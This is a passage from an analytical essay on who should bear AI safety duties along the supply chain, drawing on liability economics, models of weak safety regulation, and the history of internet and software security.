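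An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers left the main responsibility to the user, however responsible they were themselves. They also thought end users were not technical enough to benefit from details of how the system worked. Together, these attitudes would leave users responsible for a system that nobody had explained to them.

When a technological system fails, the blame may fall on the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

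One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. After years in which automation had done most of the flying, the pilots had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. They made errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

The clinician who signs off an AI summary could end up in the same position. Whether the term fits depends on how much control the clinician had. A clinician with ten minutes to search more than nine years of notes had little chance of finding the missing allergy, but one who had an hour to spare and never opened the full record was careless. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out conditions under which accountability for AI fails. They include shifting it onto the end user and shifting it onto the AI system, which cannot compensate anyone.

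### Replies to the critics

Dividing the work also has benefits, some of which go to the weaker parties. Cen and colleagues observe that the supply chain exists because specialisation improves efficiency. Specialists can also develop practices suited to their own part of the work. A clinic could not train a foundation model, so without modular products it would have no summariser. Widder and Nafus cite research suggesting that modular software may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix, although too many small modules cause other problems. An account of the burdens on the clinic should therefore include these benefits.

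AI systems do not divide as neatly as the companies that build them. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison in which a cook can take a bad tomato out of a salad, but cannot remove an ingredient from a blended soup or even be sure which one tastes wrong. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains are less modular than conventional ones, and that each participant can plausibly blame another, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment. It can therefore be useful for companies to specialise even if dividing responsibility along the same lines works badly.

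A more damaging objection is that interviews show what people think, not whether anyone was harmed. An engineer who thinks bias is the client's problem may work for a company where another team tests for it. The 27 participants were not a representative sample, and Widder and Nafus did not interview the participants' customers or the people their products affected. Neither their study nor the 2019 one followed a safeguard down the supply chain to see whether anyone carried it out.

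Engineers also sometimes act on harms outside their own part of a system. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed components that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Customers could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work. Vendor-neutral projects add safeguards too. MCP's maintainers, for example, made a login check compulsory. A claim of neutrality is therefore a poor guide to whether a maker takes precautions.

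It is also unclear how much the claim of neutrality contributes to any shift in burdens. A provider with a strong bargaining position would probably disclaim liability whatever it called its product. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares AI companies with Nike, which at first disavowed responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes on the grounds that subcontractors ran them. Nike did this without needing a theory of neutral technology. Calling a product neutral may make liability disclaimers sound more reasonable to engineers, buyers and lawmakers, but market power and the pursuit of profit could produce much the same terms anyway.

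### What would show that a shift has occurred

A critic who says that a burden has moved has to say what it moved from. If nobody ever performed a certain check, its absence downstream is a gap rather than a shift, unless the maker could realistically have performed it. A convincing case would answer four questions about a specific piece of safety work:

1. **Who does it now, and who did it before?** Useful evidence includes changes to contracts, default settings and documentation. If the work is new, the comparison is with a realistic alternative, such as a rival product whose maker does it.
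2. **Is the party that now has the work less able to do it?** Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A transfer to someone better placed on these measures is an improvement.
3. **What happened as a result?** The work may go undone or cost more in total, or more people may suffer harm without compensation.
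4. **Did the claim of neutrality make a difference?** It might appear in the maker's stated reasons, or makers who avoid the claim might behave differently. Without such evidence, a critic may have found a harmful shift but not its cause.

Suppose a framework's developers could build a protection in 300 hours. They decline, saying the framework is neutral, and leave it to 2,000 integrators who would each need five hours. The total rises from 300 hours to 10,000. If half the integrators never do it, the others still spend 5,000 hours and 1,000 products go without the protection. The comparison would change if every integrator needed its own version, because the developers could no longer do the work once for everyone.

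A large hospital group might knowingly agree to do extra checks in return for a cheaper contract, and that burden would not have been forced on it. But its patients would have had no say in the deal, so a fair count of the burdens would still have to include any patients injured because the checks failed.

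## The case for dividing duties between model makers and deployers

More than one party can usually help prevent an AI accident. In the clinic, the model maker could train its model to omit fewer details, and the integrator could copy allergies directly from the patient's record into every summary. People who favor dividing the duties want the law to give each party a reason to act. Their case rests on the decades-old economics of accident law and on recent mathematical models of how AI companies respond to safety rules.

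### Which party should take precautions

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, pay for it. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Solowey used this idea to argue that securities firms, not AI vendors, should be liable for violations, but the least-cost avoider can be either the user or the maker of a model. For example, the cheapest way to prevent an illegal client letter may be for the user to run a compliance check, but if a model drops allergies, it may be cheaper for the maker to train it better.

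Sometimes the work of preventing harm should be shared. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that both parties can help prevent, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. If the driver must pay for every accident, however the pedestrian behaves, the pedestrian has no financial reason to take care.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the clinic's summariser will omit an allergy and cause $1 million in harm. The model maker can halve that chance by spending $20,000 on training. The integrator can halve it by spending $30,000 on a separate allergy check. If both act, the chance falls to 1%.

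| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Model maker only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Integrator only | $30,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $60,000 |

The total is lowest when both act. If the model maker must pay for all the harm, the integrator gains nothing from its check and skips it, so the total is $70,000. If the integrator must pay for all of it, the model maker skips its training and the total is $80,000.

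Splitting the damages equally doesn't solve the problem. Once the model maker has acted, the integrator's check costs $30,000 and prevents another $40,000 of expected harm, but the integrator saves only $20,000, so it will not run the check.

A rule that depends on how each party behaved works better. Suppose the integrator pays if it skipped the check, and the model maker pays otherwise. Skipping the check would expose the integrator to at least $50,000 in expected damages, so it prefers to spend $30,000 on the check. With the check in place, the model maker can cut its expected damages from $50,000 to $10,000 by spending $20,000. Both parties therefore take precautions, and a patient who is still harmed receives compensation. The drawback is that a court has to work out what each party should have done and whether they did it.

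### When the responsible party cannot pay

The calculation assumed that everyone could pay for the harm they caused. Shavell dropped that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because it can lose no more than it owns.

Suppose the integrator is a two-person company with $200,000. If it skips the allergy check, it faces a 5% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $10,000. The check costs $30,000, so skipping it is cheaper. Under the same rule, the company would need at least $600,000 to lose before it had a financial reason to run the check. If the accident happens, the integrator can pay the patient at most $200,000 of the $1 million.

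A legislature could require the integrator to carry insurance, and the insurer might then insist on the check. The legislature could also require the check directly and inspect for it before anyone is hurt. A third option is to make the model maker pay whatever the integrator cannot. This would give the model maker a reason to ask about its customers' safety work, but also to turn small customers away, and even a very large company would be unable to pay if the harm were large enough.

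AI agents may make the problem more common. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result still depends on scarce human time. A company can then profit from agents whose work it has not checked, while other people bear much of the risk. The paper recommends liability rules that make companies pay for rare but very large losses. By Shavell's reasoning, such rules will have less effect on companies with little to lose.

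### Matching duties to capacities

If no party has all the knowledge, control, staff and money, one response is to give each party the duties that fit what it has. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. In the clinic, a division of this kind might look as follows:

- The model maker tests how often its model omits important details from long records, reduces the problem where it can, and tells customers what remains.
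- The integrator tests the assembled product on realistic records, because it is the first party able to see how the parts interact.
- The clinic decides when clinicians must still open the full record, gives them time to do so, and reports errors.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) work out a similar division of duties for companies and individuals that modify someone else's foundation model. A modifier may deliberately retrain a model to remove its refusals, or accidentally make it more dangerous, for example when a legitimate improvement to its abilities also helps criminals. As elsewhere in the chain, the original developer and the modifier may each know too little to manage the risk alone.

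Williams and colleagues would place duties first on the upstream maker, which generally has more resources. They expect that regulation will have to require makers to reduce the risks of later modifications, for instance by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can change. They would add duties for a downstream developer only where it could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties might include testing the modified model for dangerous new abilities and reporting incidents. They worry that stricter upstream rules could lead makers to be too restrictive, and that rules for every downstream developer would be hard to enforce and would burden small ones most.

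The proposal does not cover a clinic that uses a model without modifying it. The EU's AI Act is broader and sets separate duties for model makers and for companies further down the supply chain.

Dividing the duties carries its own risk. Each party may do less because it expects another to make up the difference.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this risk. It has an upstream firm that makes a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for one use. In the terms used for the clinic, the downstream firm is the integrator. The game has four steps:

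1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, called a floor, for one firm or both.
2. The upstream firm brings the product to safety level *u*, or quits.
3. The downstream firm leaves the safety level there or raises it, so that the finished product has safety level *s*, or it quits.
4. The firms share the revenue. If either has quit, both get nothing.

Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

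Upstream payoff = *δrs* − *c₀u*²

Downstream payoff = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c₁*(*s* − *u*)²

Here *r* is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, *δ* is the upstream firm's share of that revenue, and *c₀* and *c₁* set how expensive safety work is for each firm. The cost grows with the square of the work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

Now let *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the downstream firm gains 0.5 in revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It stops after adding 0.25, because further safety would cost more than it earned. It adds the same amount whatever the upstream firm has done. The upstream firm faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

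Suppose the regulator then requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but the upstream firm can now do no safety work and leave the downstream firm to reach 0.49 alone. If it does, safety falls to 0.49, and the upstream firm loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The downstream firm receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.2401 on safety, nearly four times as much as before. The remaining 0.0049 is just enough to keep it from quitting.

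The upstream firm could profit from this only because the rule commits the downstream firm to making up the shortfall in safety. Without the rule, if the upstream firm had done nothing, the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25, and both would have shared the revenue from a much less safe product.

The same formulas give the results for other floors:

| Floor | Upstream work | Downstream work | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
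|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Upstream 0.50, downstream 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

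Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In this version of the game, for any costs and any split that gives both firms some revenue, at least one downstream floor below the unregulated safety level makes the product less safe. The proof follows the reasoning above. If the floor is only slightly below the unregulated level, the upstream firm loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to the floor but saves a substantial part of its costs.

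Negotiating over the revenue does not prevent this either. In one example, the firms learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. The upstream firm takes 87.75% of the revenue and does half the safety work. The final safety level is still 0.49, and the downstream firm's payoff is zero.

### Only weak floors backfire

A safety floor above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because a product that meets it is safer than before. A very low floor has no effect, because the upstream firm would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. If the firms split revenue equally and all costs equal 1, a downstream floor lowers safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50, and by at most about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues find a wider range and a larger fall when the upstream firm takes a bigger share of the revenue.

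In the model, some rules aimed at the point of use therefore still improve safety. A downstream floor of 1 doubles safety, but it also reduces the downstream firm's payoff to zero while more than doubling the upstream firm's. The upstream firm does just enough work to keep its partner from quitting. This may matter more than the backfiring when deciding who should carry the burden, since a strong rule on the downstream firm can make the product safer and still leave that firm, the weaker party, worse off.

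Floors of 0.50 upstream and 1 downstream reach the same safety level and raise both firms' payoffs to 0.25. The firms could have agreed to those amounts without a regulator, but the agreement would not have held. Once the upstream firm had done its part, the downstream firm could earn more by adding only 0.25, and the upstream firm would expect this. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Floors for both firms let the upstream firm rely on the downstream firm to do its part.

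Regulating both firms prevents the backfiring only if the upstream floor is high enough. If the regulator adds an upstream floor of 0.10 to the downstream floor of 0.49, the upstream firm does only the required 0.10, and safety is still 0.49. The backfiring stops once the upstream floor reaches about 0.24, close to what the firm would have done without any rule. A token duty on model makers, such as publishing a short document, might therefore do little to prevent the backfiring.

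### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification is that safety is a single number to which both firms contribute in the same way, so if the upstream firm does 0.25 less, the downstream firm can replace exactly that amount. In the clinic, the integrator might be able to add an allergy check but may be unable to correct a weakness in the AI model that it cannot see. Upstream cuts could then do more damage than the simplification implies. Other upstream work may be useless in a particular setting, and cutting it would do less damage than implied.

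In the model, the downstream firm also always complies or quits. With a floor of 0.49 and no upstream work, it earns 0.0049 by complying. If it could ignore the rule without penalty, it would add only 0.25 and earn 0.0625. An upstream firm that did no safety work, wrongly expecting compliance, would then have contributed to a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.49. A small company that inspectors rarely visit might well risk ignoring the rule.

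The game's payoffs measure only the two firms' profits, so a rule that "benefits both players" may or may not be good for patients. Patients matter only indirectly, because the firms earn more from a safer product. That assumes buyers can recognise safety and will pay for it, which is doubtful when so few companies publish their test results. In a fuller version of the game, performance also earns revenue, and a weak safety floor can still backfire by reducing safety work, as long as the market rewards some of that work. If the firms would do none without a rule, a weak floor cannot reduce it.

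Laufer and colleagues have no data on real companies, so their work can't show whether an actual law falls in the range that backfires. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an essay for Fast Company Middle East, one of the researchers reports that *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has published the paper and says the model is "not a measure of any existing law". The essay draws an analogy with food. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but put no duties on suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. How much they relaxed them would depend on their other reasons to keep checking, such as their reputation, which the model does not measure.

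### A market with several downstream firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. Tsoy considers one upstream firm that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gave wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, it would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

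The upstream firm first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much further training to do for their own use, then compete for customers. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The upstream firm still has a reason to make its model safer, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses.

Tsoy assumes that the downstream firms are alike, that access to the AI model doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. In Tsoy's model, accidents become less likely as the firms collect more safety data, but each addition helps less than the last. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and like the backfiring model, it uses no data on what companies do.

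In this market, a weak safety floor for downstream firms changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is how downstream firms decide how much safety to add. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated downstream firm adds a fixed amount however safe the product already is, whereas in Tsoy's, each downstream firm adds whatever the finished product needs to reach the firm's target. A floor below that target therefore gives the upstream firm no new opportunity to do less. Whether weak rules backfire may depend on whether real integrators do more testing when they receive a worse model.

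Tsoy also examines what happens when the law moves some of the cost of accidents to the upstream firm. In this variant, the upstream firm and each customer negotiate the fee and the customer's safety work together. Suppose an agency pays a fee of $100 and expects accidents to cost it another $30. If the law makes the upstream firm pay $10 of that $30, it raises the fee to $110. The agency still pays $130 in total, and neither firm changes its safety work. Adding new liability, rather than moving existing liability, gives the firms more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable, which discourages investment.

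This is a serious problem for anyone who wants upstream liability in order to relieve small integrators, because they may end up paying for it through higher prices. But the result assumes that downstream firms could have paid for the accidents themselves, and the two-person integrator could not. It faced an expected loss of only $10,000 when the expected harm was $50,000, and the patient bore the rest. If the model maker became liable for all of the harm, its fee might rise by up to $50,000, but the patient would have someone able to pay. The model maker could also offer a discount of up to $40,000 to integrators that add the allergy check, and a discount of more than $30,000 would make the check worthwhile for them. This arrangement would work only if the model maker could confirm that integrators had added the check, and it might still price some of them out of the market.

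In both models, a minimum safety requirement for the upstream firm does not make the finished product less safe, and a downstream requirement above the level that firms would reach anyway makes it safer, unless that requirement is so strict that firms leave the market. In both, without rules, the upstream firm may do less safety work than would maximise the firms' combined profit, because it pays the full cost of that work and receives only part of the benefit. Laufer and colleagues find that downstream firms also do less than that amount, whereas Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes them to do more.

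Together, the models moderately support placing substantial duties on upstream makers, whatever duties downstream firms have. They give much weaker support to the claim that rules for downstream firms reduce safety, because that result depends on how high the minimum standard is set and how the downstream firm responds.

### Questions of fact that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement between the three positions comes down to what is true of a particular risk and a particular supply chain:

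1. **Can the maker recognise the danger before it knows the setting?** A maker can test whether its model drops items from long records, but it cannot see the attachment to a phishing email. The more risks resemble the email, the stronger the case for safety at the point of use.
2. **Can deployers do the work, and do they do it?** If most deployers lack the time or information, leaving safety to them means that much of it will not happen.
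3. **Is one upstream fix cheaper than many downstream ones?** A fair comparison includes the legitimate uses that an upstream restriction would block, and the downstream products that would go without protection if each integrator had to build its own.
4. **Do companies do less when somebody else becomes responsible?** The backfiring model predicts that model makers will cut their safety work after a weak rule for downstream firms, and Tsoy's model predicts that they will not. Records of testing budgets before and after such a rule would help to settle this.
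5. **Who can pay for the harm?** If integrators have enough money or insurance, making them liable can both encourage precautions and compensate victims. If they do not, the case for upstream liability or for inspection in advance is stronger.
6. **Who bears the cost of a new duty in the end?** Prices and contract terms would show whether upstream makers absorb it, pass it on to integrators, or stop serving the smallest ones.
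7. **Do duties on makers concentrate the market?** Howard expects them to leave a few large companies in control. If small makers can meet the duties at reasonable cost, or if the duties apply only to large ones, that objection loses much of its force.

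## What the internet's end-to-end design did to security at the endpoints

The internet offers evidence on several of these questions, especially whether the people at the edges can do the safety work. Its networks mostly carry data without examining it, so for years home computer owners had to keep viruses off their own machines, and many were unable to. Engineers and legal scholars often defended this division of responsibility by citing the end-to-end argument, but the argument is narrower than that use suggests.

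### Copying a file safely

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains the argument with a program that copies a file from a disk on computer A to a disk on computer B. A's disk may return bad data, software on either computer may introduce an error, the network may lose or alter part of the file, or either computer may crash partway through.

Even if engineers made the network perfectly reliable, the program would still have to guard against bad disks, faulty software and crashes. It could do so with a single check. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After computer B writes the file to its disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums differ, the program tries the transfer again. This check also catches the network's errors, so a perfectly reliable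 network would not make the final copy more accurate.

Saltzer and colleagues concluded that a network cannot provide a function that only the applications at its ends can carry out completely and correctly, though it can still improve performance. For example, if the network loses one message in every hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives intact on about 37% of attempts, and a file of 1,000 messages on about one attempt in 23,000. Making such a network more reliable is well worth some effort, but the network does not have to be perfect.

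The paper also describes how programmers at MIT trusted a partial safeguard. Their network checked data each time it travelled between gateways, the machines that connected local networks. The programmers assumed that their transfers were safe, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files, which their owners had to correct by hand from old listings. An integrator who assumes that a model's built-in refusals cover everything could make the same mistake. That risk gives makers good reason to be clear about what a safeguard covers, but it doesn't justify leaving the safeguard out.

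The clinic's summariser also needs a check at the end, because only someone with both the full record and the finished summary can see that the penicillin allergy is missing. But a checksum takes almost no computation and misses very little, whereas a clinician has to reread the record and may overlook the same entry. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of missing allergies. If the model's maker halves the number of omissions, the number that get past the clinicians also halves. When the final check misses this much, upstream work makes the result itself safer, which it could not do for the file.

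Saltzer and colleagues examined where a function could succeed, but did not discuss who should bear the loss when it fails. The ends in their main example are programs, so even a strict reading assigns the work to the developers who write those programs and does not cover the people who only use them.

### The broader version of the argument

In 1998 the same three engineers, Reed, Saltzer and Clark, published a stricter rule in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*. Under this rule, a layer of a network should carry out a function only if everything that uses the layer needs the function and the layer can carry it out completely. They wanted to keep the network simple so that people could build applications that nobody had foreseen. They argued that the experiments that led to the web could not have happened if the internet's designers had tuned it for telephone-style connections.

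The legal scholar Barbara van Schewick, in *Do we need a new generativity principle?*, calls the 1984 rule the narrow version and the 1998 rule the broad version. Suppose a network could completely block an attack that only a tenth of its users ever face. The narrow version would let the network block it, but the broad version would leave the job to those users so that the other nine-tenths would not be burdened by a function they do not need. Van Schewick notes that the engineers never drew attention to the change, which she thinks explains some of the confusion about what the end-to-end argument requires. Under the broad version, an agent protocol such as MCP could include a login check that every user needs, but not a rule about medical records.

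The 1998 paper also has a footnote about endpoints that cannot cooperate. Its example is Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. An attacker can sometimes record a valid login message and send it again later. Version 4 of Kerberos left application programmers to prevent this, but few of them understood how, so version 5 built the protection into the interface they all used. The engineers, who had devised the end-to-end argument, remarked that few such cases had turned up in 20 years, but they accepted that a shared component should take over a safeguard that the developers using the component keep getting wrong.

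### Owners who could not secure their machines

The end-to-end argument had meanwhile become a political ideal. A 2004 memo by the Network Working Group, a body of internet engineers, traces how advice about where not to put functions in a network had widened to cover openness and users' freedom of choice. In *The Generative Internet*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2006) objected that this ideal rests on "an increasingly unreliable presumption" that whoever runs a computer can readily choose how it works. Network engineers had responded to viruses and spam by recommending more network capacity and better protection on users' machines, but Zittrain wrote that most consumers were in no position to maintain that protection.

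Zittrain feared that consumers would grow tired of viruses and buy locked-down devices that ran only approved software. Outsiders could then no longer offer people new programs without anyone's permission, the freedom that supporters of the end-to-end argument wanted to protect. He called this openness to unplanned contributions "generativity", and proposed that engineers make security changes wherever they would harm it least. In the medium term, for instance, internet providers might screen out viruses so that owners would not have to update their PCs constantly. He conceded that the same screening could lead to other kinds of filtering.

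After Zittrain had developed the idea in a book, van Schewick replied that the end-to-end argument never prohibited security functions in the network. Engineers have to consider each function separately. If only the network can identify and stop an attack that floods a website with traffic, they may put the defence there. Encryption between two people works completely only if their own devices do it, so it belongs at the endpoints. She added that engineers may depart from the broad version of the argument for good reasons if they first consider the long-term effect on the network's ability to change.

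She and Zittrain therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers need a new principle. On either view, an AI company cannot cite the internet as a general reason for leaving safety to deployers. It would have to show, for each safeguard, that deployers can implement it.

That leaves open whether "can" means technically possible or feasible for the owner in practice. A home computer can run antivirus software, so in principle its owner can deal with viruses completely, but the owner may not know that the software has expired. In van Schewick's example of an attack that only the network can stop, the endpoint lacks the technical means. Zittrain's consumers had the means but not the skill or time, so they were more like the programmers who struggled with Kerberos.

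*Rethinking the design of the Internet*, by Blumenthal and Clark, pointed out in 2001 that the end-to-end design also assumed the two endpoints could trust each other. In the file-transfer example, both computers want the copy to succeed, but on the public internet the party at the other end may be a spammer or a thief. Blumenthal and Clark wrote that, of all the changes to the internet, "the loss of trust may be the most fundamental". They also observed that when functions are put at the ends, somebody has to install, configure and upgrade software there, and a consumer with several devices may well set one up incorrectly. They still wanted to preserve the open network because it let people introduce new applications.

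In a later paper, *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". A function should go wherever users can trust somebody to do it reliably, which may be on a machine they do not own. Email is their clearest case. A mail provider can compare messages sent to many people to recognise spam that a single recipient might miss, and it can stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. Companies that host AI models have a similar advantage in spotting misuse. Clark and Blumenthal add the condition that users should have a real choice of provider.

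### Infected computers and internet providers

In 1988 the first internet worm disrupted between 5% and 10% of the 60,000 computers then online. Professionals ran most of the machines on the early internet, and they generally installed security fixes when told to. Most people who joined in the following decades lacked that training. In an essay for Boston Review, Zittrain cites a December 2005 study in which 81% of home computers lacked basic protection such as current antivirus software or an effective firewall. Criminals joined infected machines into botnets, networks they could control remotely to send spam or attack websites. Dave Dagon, a researcher, put the number of infected computers at close to 30 million, but he had recently started a company to fight botnets, so his estimate needs some caution.

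An infected computer often kept working, and its owner might notice nothing. Much of the damage fell on the people who received its spam or ran the websites it attacked. So even an owner who knew how to clean the machine had less reason to do it than the total damage would justify.

Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, estimated where infected machines were from the addresses that sent spam. They write that home users and small firms often under-protect their computers, and that efforts aimed at these users are useful but insufficient. MarkJ (2010) reports in *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and SPAM* that the networks of about 200 providers contained between 60% and 74% of infected machines from 2005 to 2009, and that 50 providers accounted for half of the total. Providers therefore looked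 like a more manageable target than users, since a government can negotiate with 50 companies much more easily than it can train millions of households.

The study also suggests that what providers do makes a difference. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010) reports that providers working under similar conditions could differ tenfold in their number of infected machines, and that the differences stayed fairly stable even as the attacks changed. Large providers had fewer infected machines per customer than small ones. These are correlations, and counting addresses is an imprecise way to count computers because providers often reassign them. But a stable tenfold gap would be hard to explain if only customers' habits mattered.

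Asking owners to clean up afterwards had disappointing results. The Conficker worm began to spread in late 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Defenders later took over the addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which let researchers count the machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million were still infected after six years, although the attackers had long since abandoned them. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet's software.

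Several countries, including Germany and Australia, had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these centres had reduced Conficker infections. Differences in technological development and use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. The 2010 study had found that government efforts seemed to help, but it measured machines sending spam. Conficker's machines were mostly idle, so providers may have felt less pressure to follow up with their owners. Neither study suggests that telling owners about a problem is a good substitute for preventing it.

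### A filter that protects somebody else

Internet providers have sometimes failed to block packets with false return addresses, a safeguard that only they could supply. The computer that sends a packet writes the return address, so an attacker can send small requests to thousands of servers under a victim's address, and the servers then flood the victim with replies. The victim cannot easily tell where the requests came from. The attacker's provider can stop these requests because it knows which addresses its customers use and can discard packets that carry any other.

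In 2000, Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie recommended that providers filter out traffic with false source addresses. In 2019, Matthew Luckie and his colleagues reported in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that at least a quarter of the networks they had tested still let such traffic out. Volunteers ran the test software, so the networks were not a random sample, but this is still a poor record for a measure that engineers had understood for two decades.

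The explanation is largely economic. Suppose the filter costs a provider $10,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of damage, 1% of which would have fallen on the provider's own customers. The filter prevents damage worth 20 times its cost, but it saves those customers only $2,000, so they have little reason to pay for it. Nearly all the benefit goes to other companies' customers.

This failure does not follow from the end-to-end argument, which allows the network to do what the ends cannot. The providers had the knowledge, the control and the money, but little reason to act. An AI company could be in a similar position if its model's failures mostly hurt people who are not its customers, such as patients. An upstream maker may therefore fail to prevent a harm even when it is best able to do so.

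### Moving the work to the software's maker

From the early 2000s, software companies took over much of the security work that owners had neglected. In 2004 Microsoft used an update to Windows XP to turn on a firewall by default and press users to switch on automatic updates. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself without requiring users' approval. Windows 10, released in 2015, installed updates on home computers automatically.

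Engineers call a product secure by default if the safe setting applies unless someone deliberately changes it. This protects owners who do nothing, who would have been exposed on older computers. The protection still runs at the endpoint, consistent with the end-to-end argument, but the maker handles most of it. Reed and colleagues drew a related distinction in 1998, writing that end-to-end arguments concern "who should provide the code, not which box it should run on". They meant the division between network and application designers, but the distinction also helps explain how a safeguard can run on a user's machine without the user having to build or maintain it.

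Encryption followed a similar path. Website operators once had to buy a certificate and install it by hand before browsers could connect to their sites securely. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in 2015, issues certificates free and automates the process. It reported in 2020 that the share of page loads using encryption had risen from 58% in June 2017 to 81%. Browser makers also contributed to the increase by marking unencrypted sites as "not secure". Visitors did not have to learn anything about encryption to benefit from these changes.

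When one company handles security for many computers, a single mistake can affect all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A maker that can repair a product remotely can also remove features its customers rely on. Zittrain made this complaint about phones and online services, which their providers can reprogram without the user's agreement.

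A security fix for a browser usually leaves most of the browser's behaviour alone, but retraining an AI model so that its summaries omit fewer allergies may also change how it handles dosages, and the integrator would have to retest the summariser to find out. Automatic updates would therefore save the clinic and its integrator less work than they saved the owners of home computers. Default settings in the surrounding software are more comparable to those on home computers. If a framework makes tool calls wait for human approval by default, it protects even an integrator who never reads the manual, although a person who has to approve hundreds of calls a day may stop reading them.

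### The US attempt to shift the burden by law

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 explicitly aimed to move this responsibility from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations "most capable and best-positioned to reduce risks for all of us". The administration wanted Congress to stop software makers with market power from using contracts to disclaim all liability. Companies that followed secure development practices would get a legal shield, known as a safe harbour. The strategy also said that open-source developers should not be held responsible when others build their components into commercial products.

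Congress had passed no such liability law by the time President Biden left office in January 2025. Instead, 68 software makers signed a voluntary pledge in May 2024 to work towards goals such as getting rid of default passwords. The government also used its power as a customer. From 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to have their suppliers state that they developed software securely, and an order that Biden signed in his last week would have had a federal agency check the evidence for those statements.

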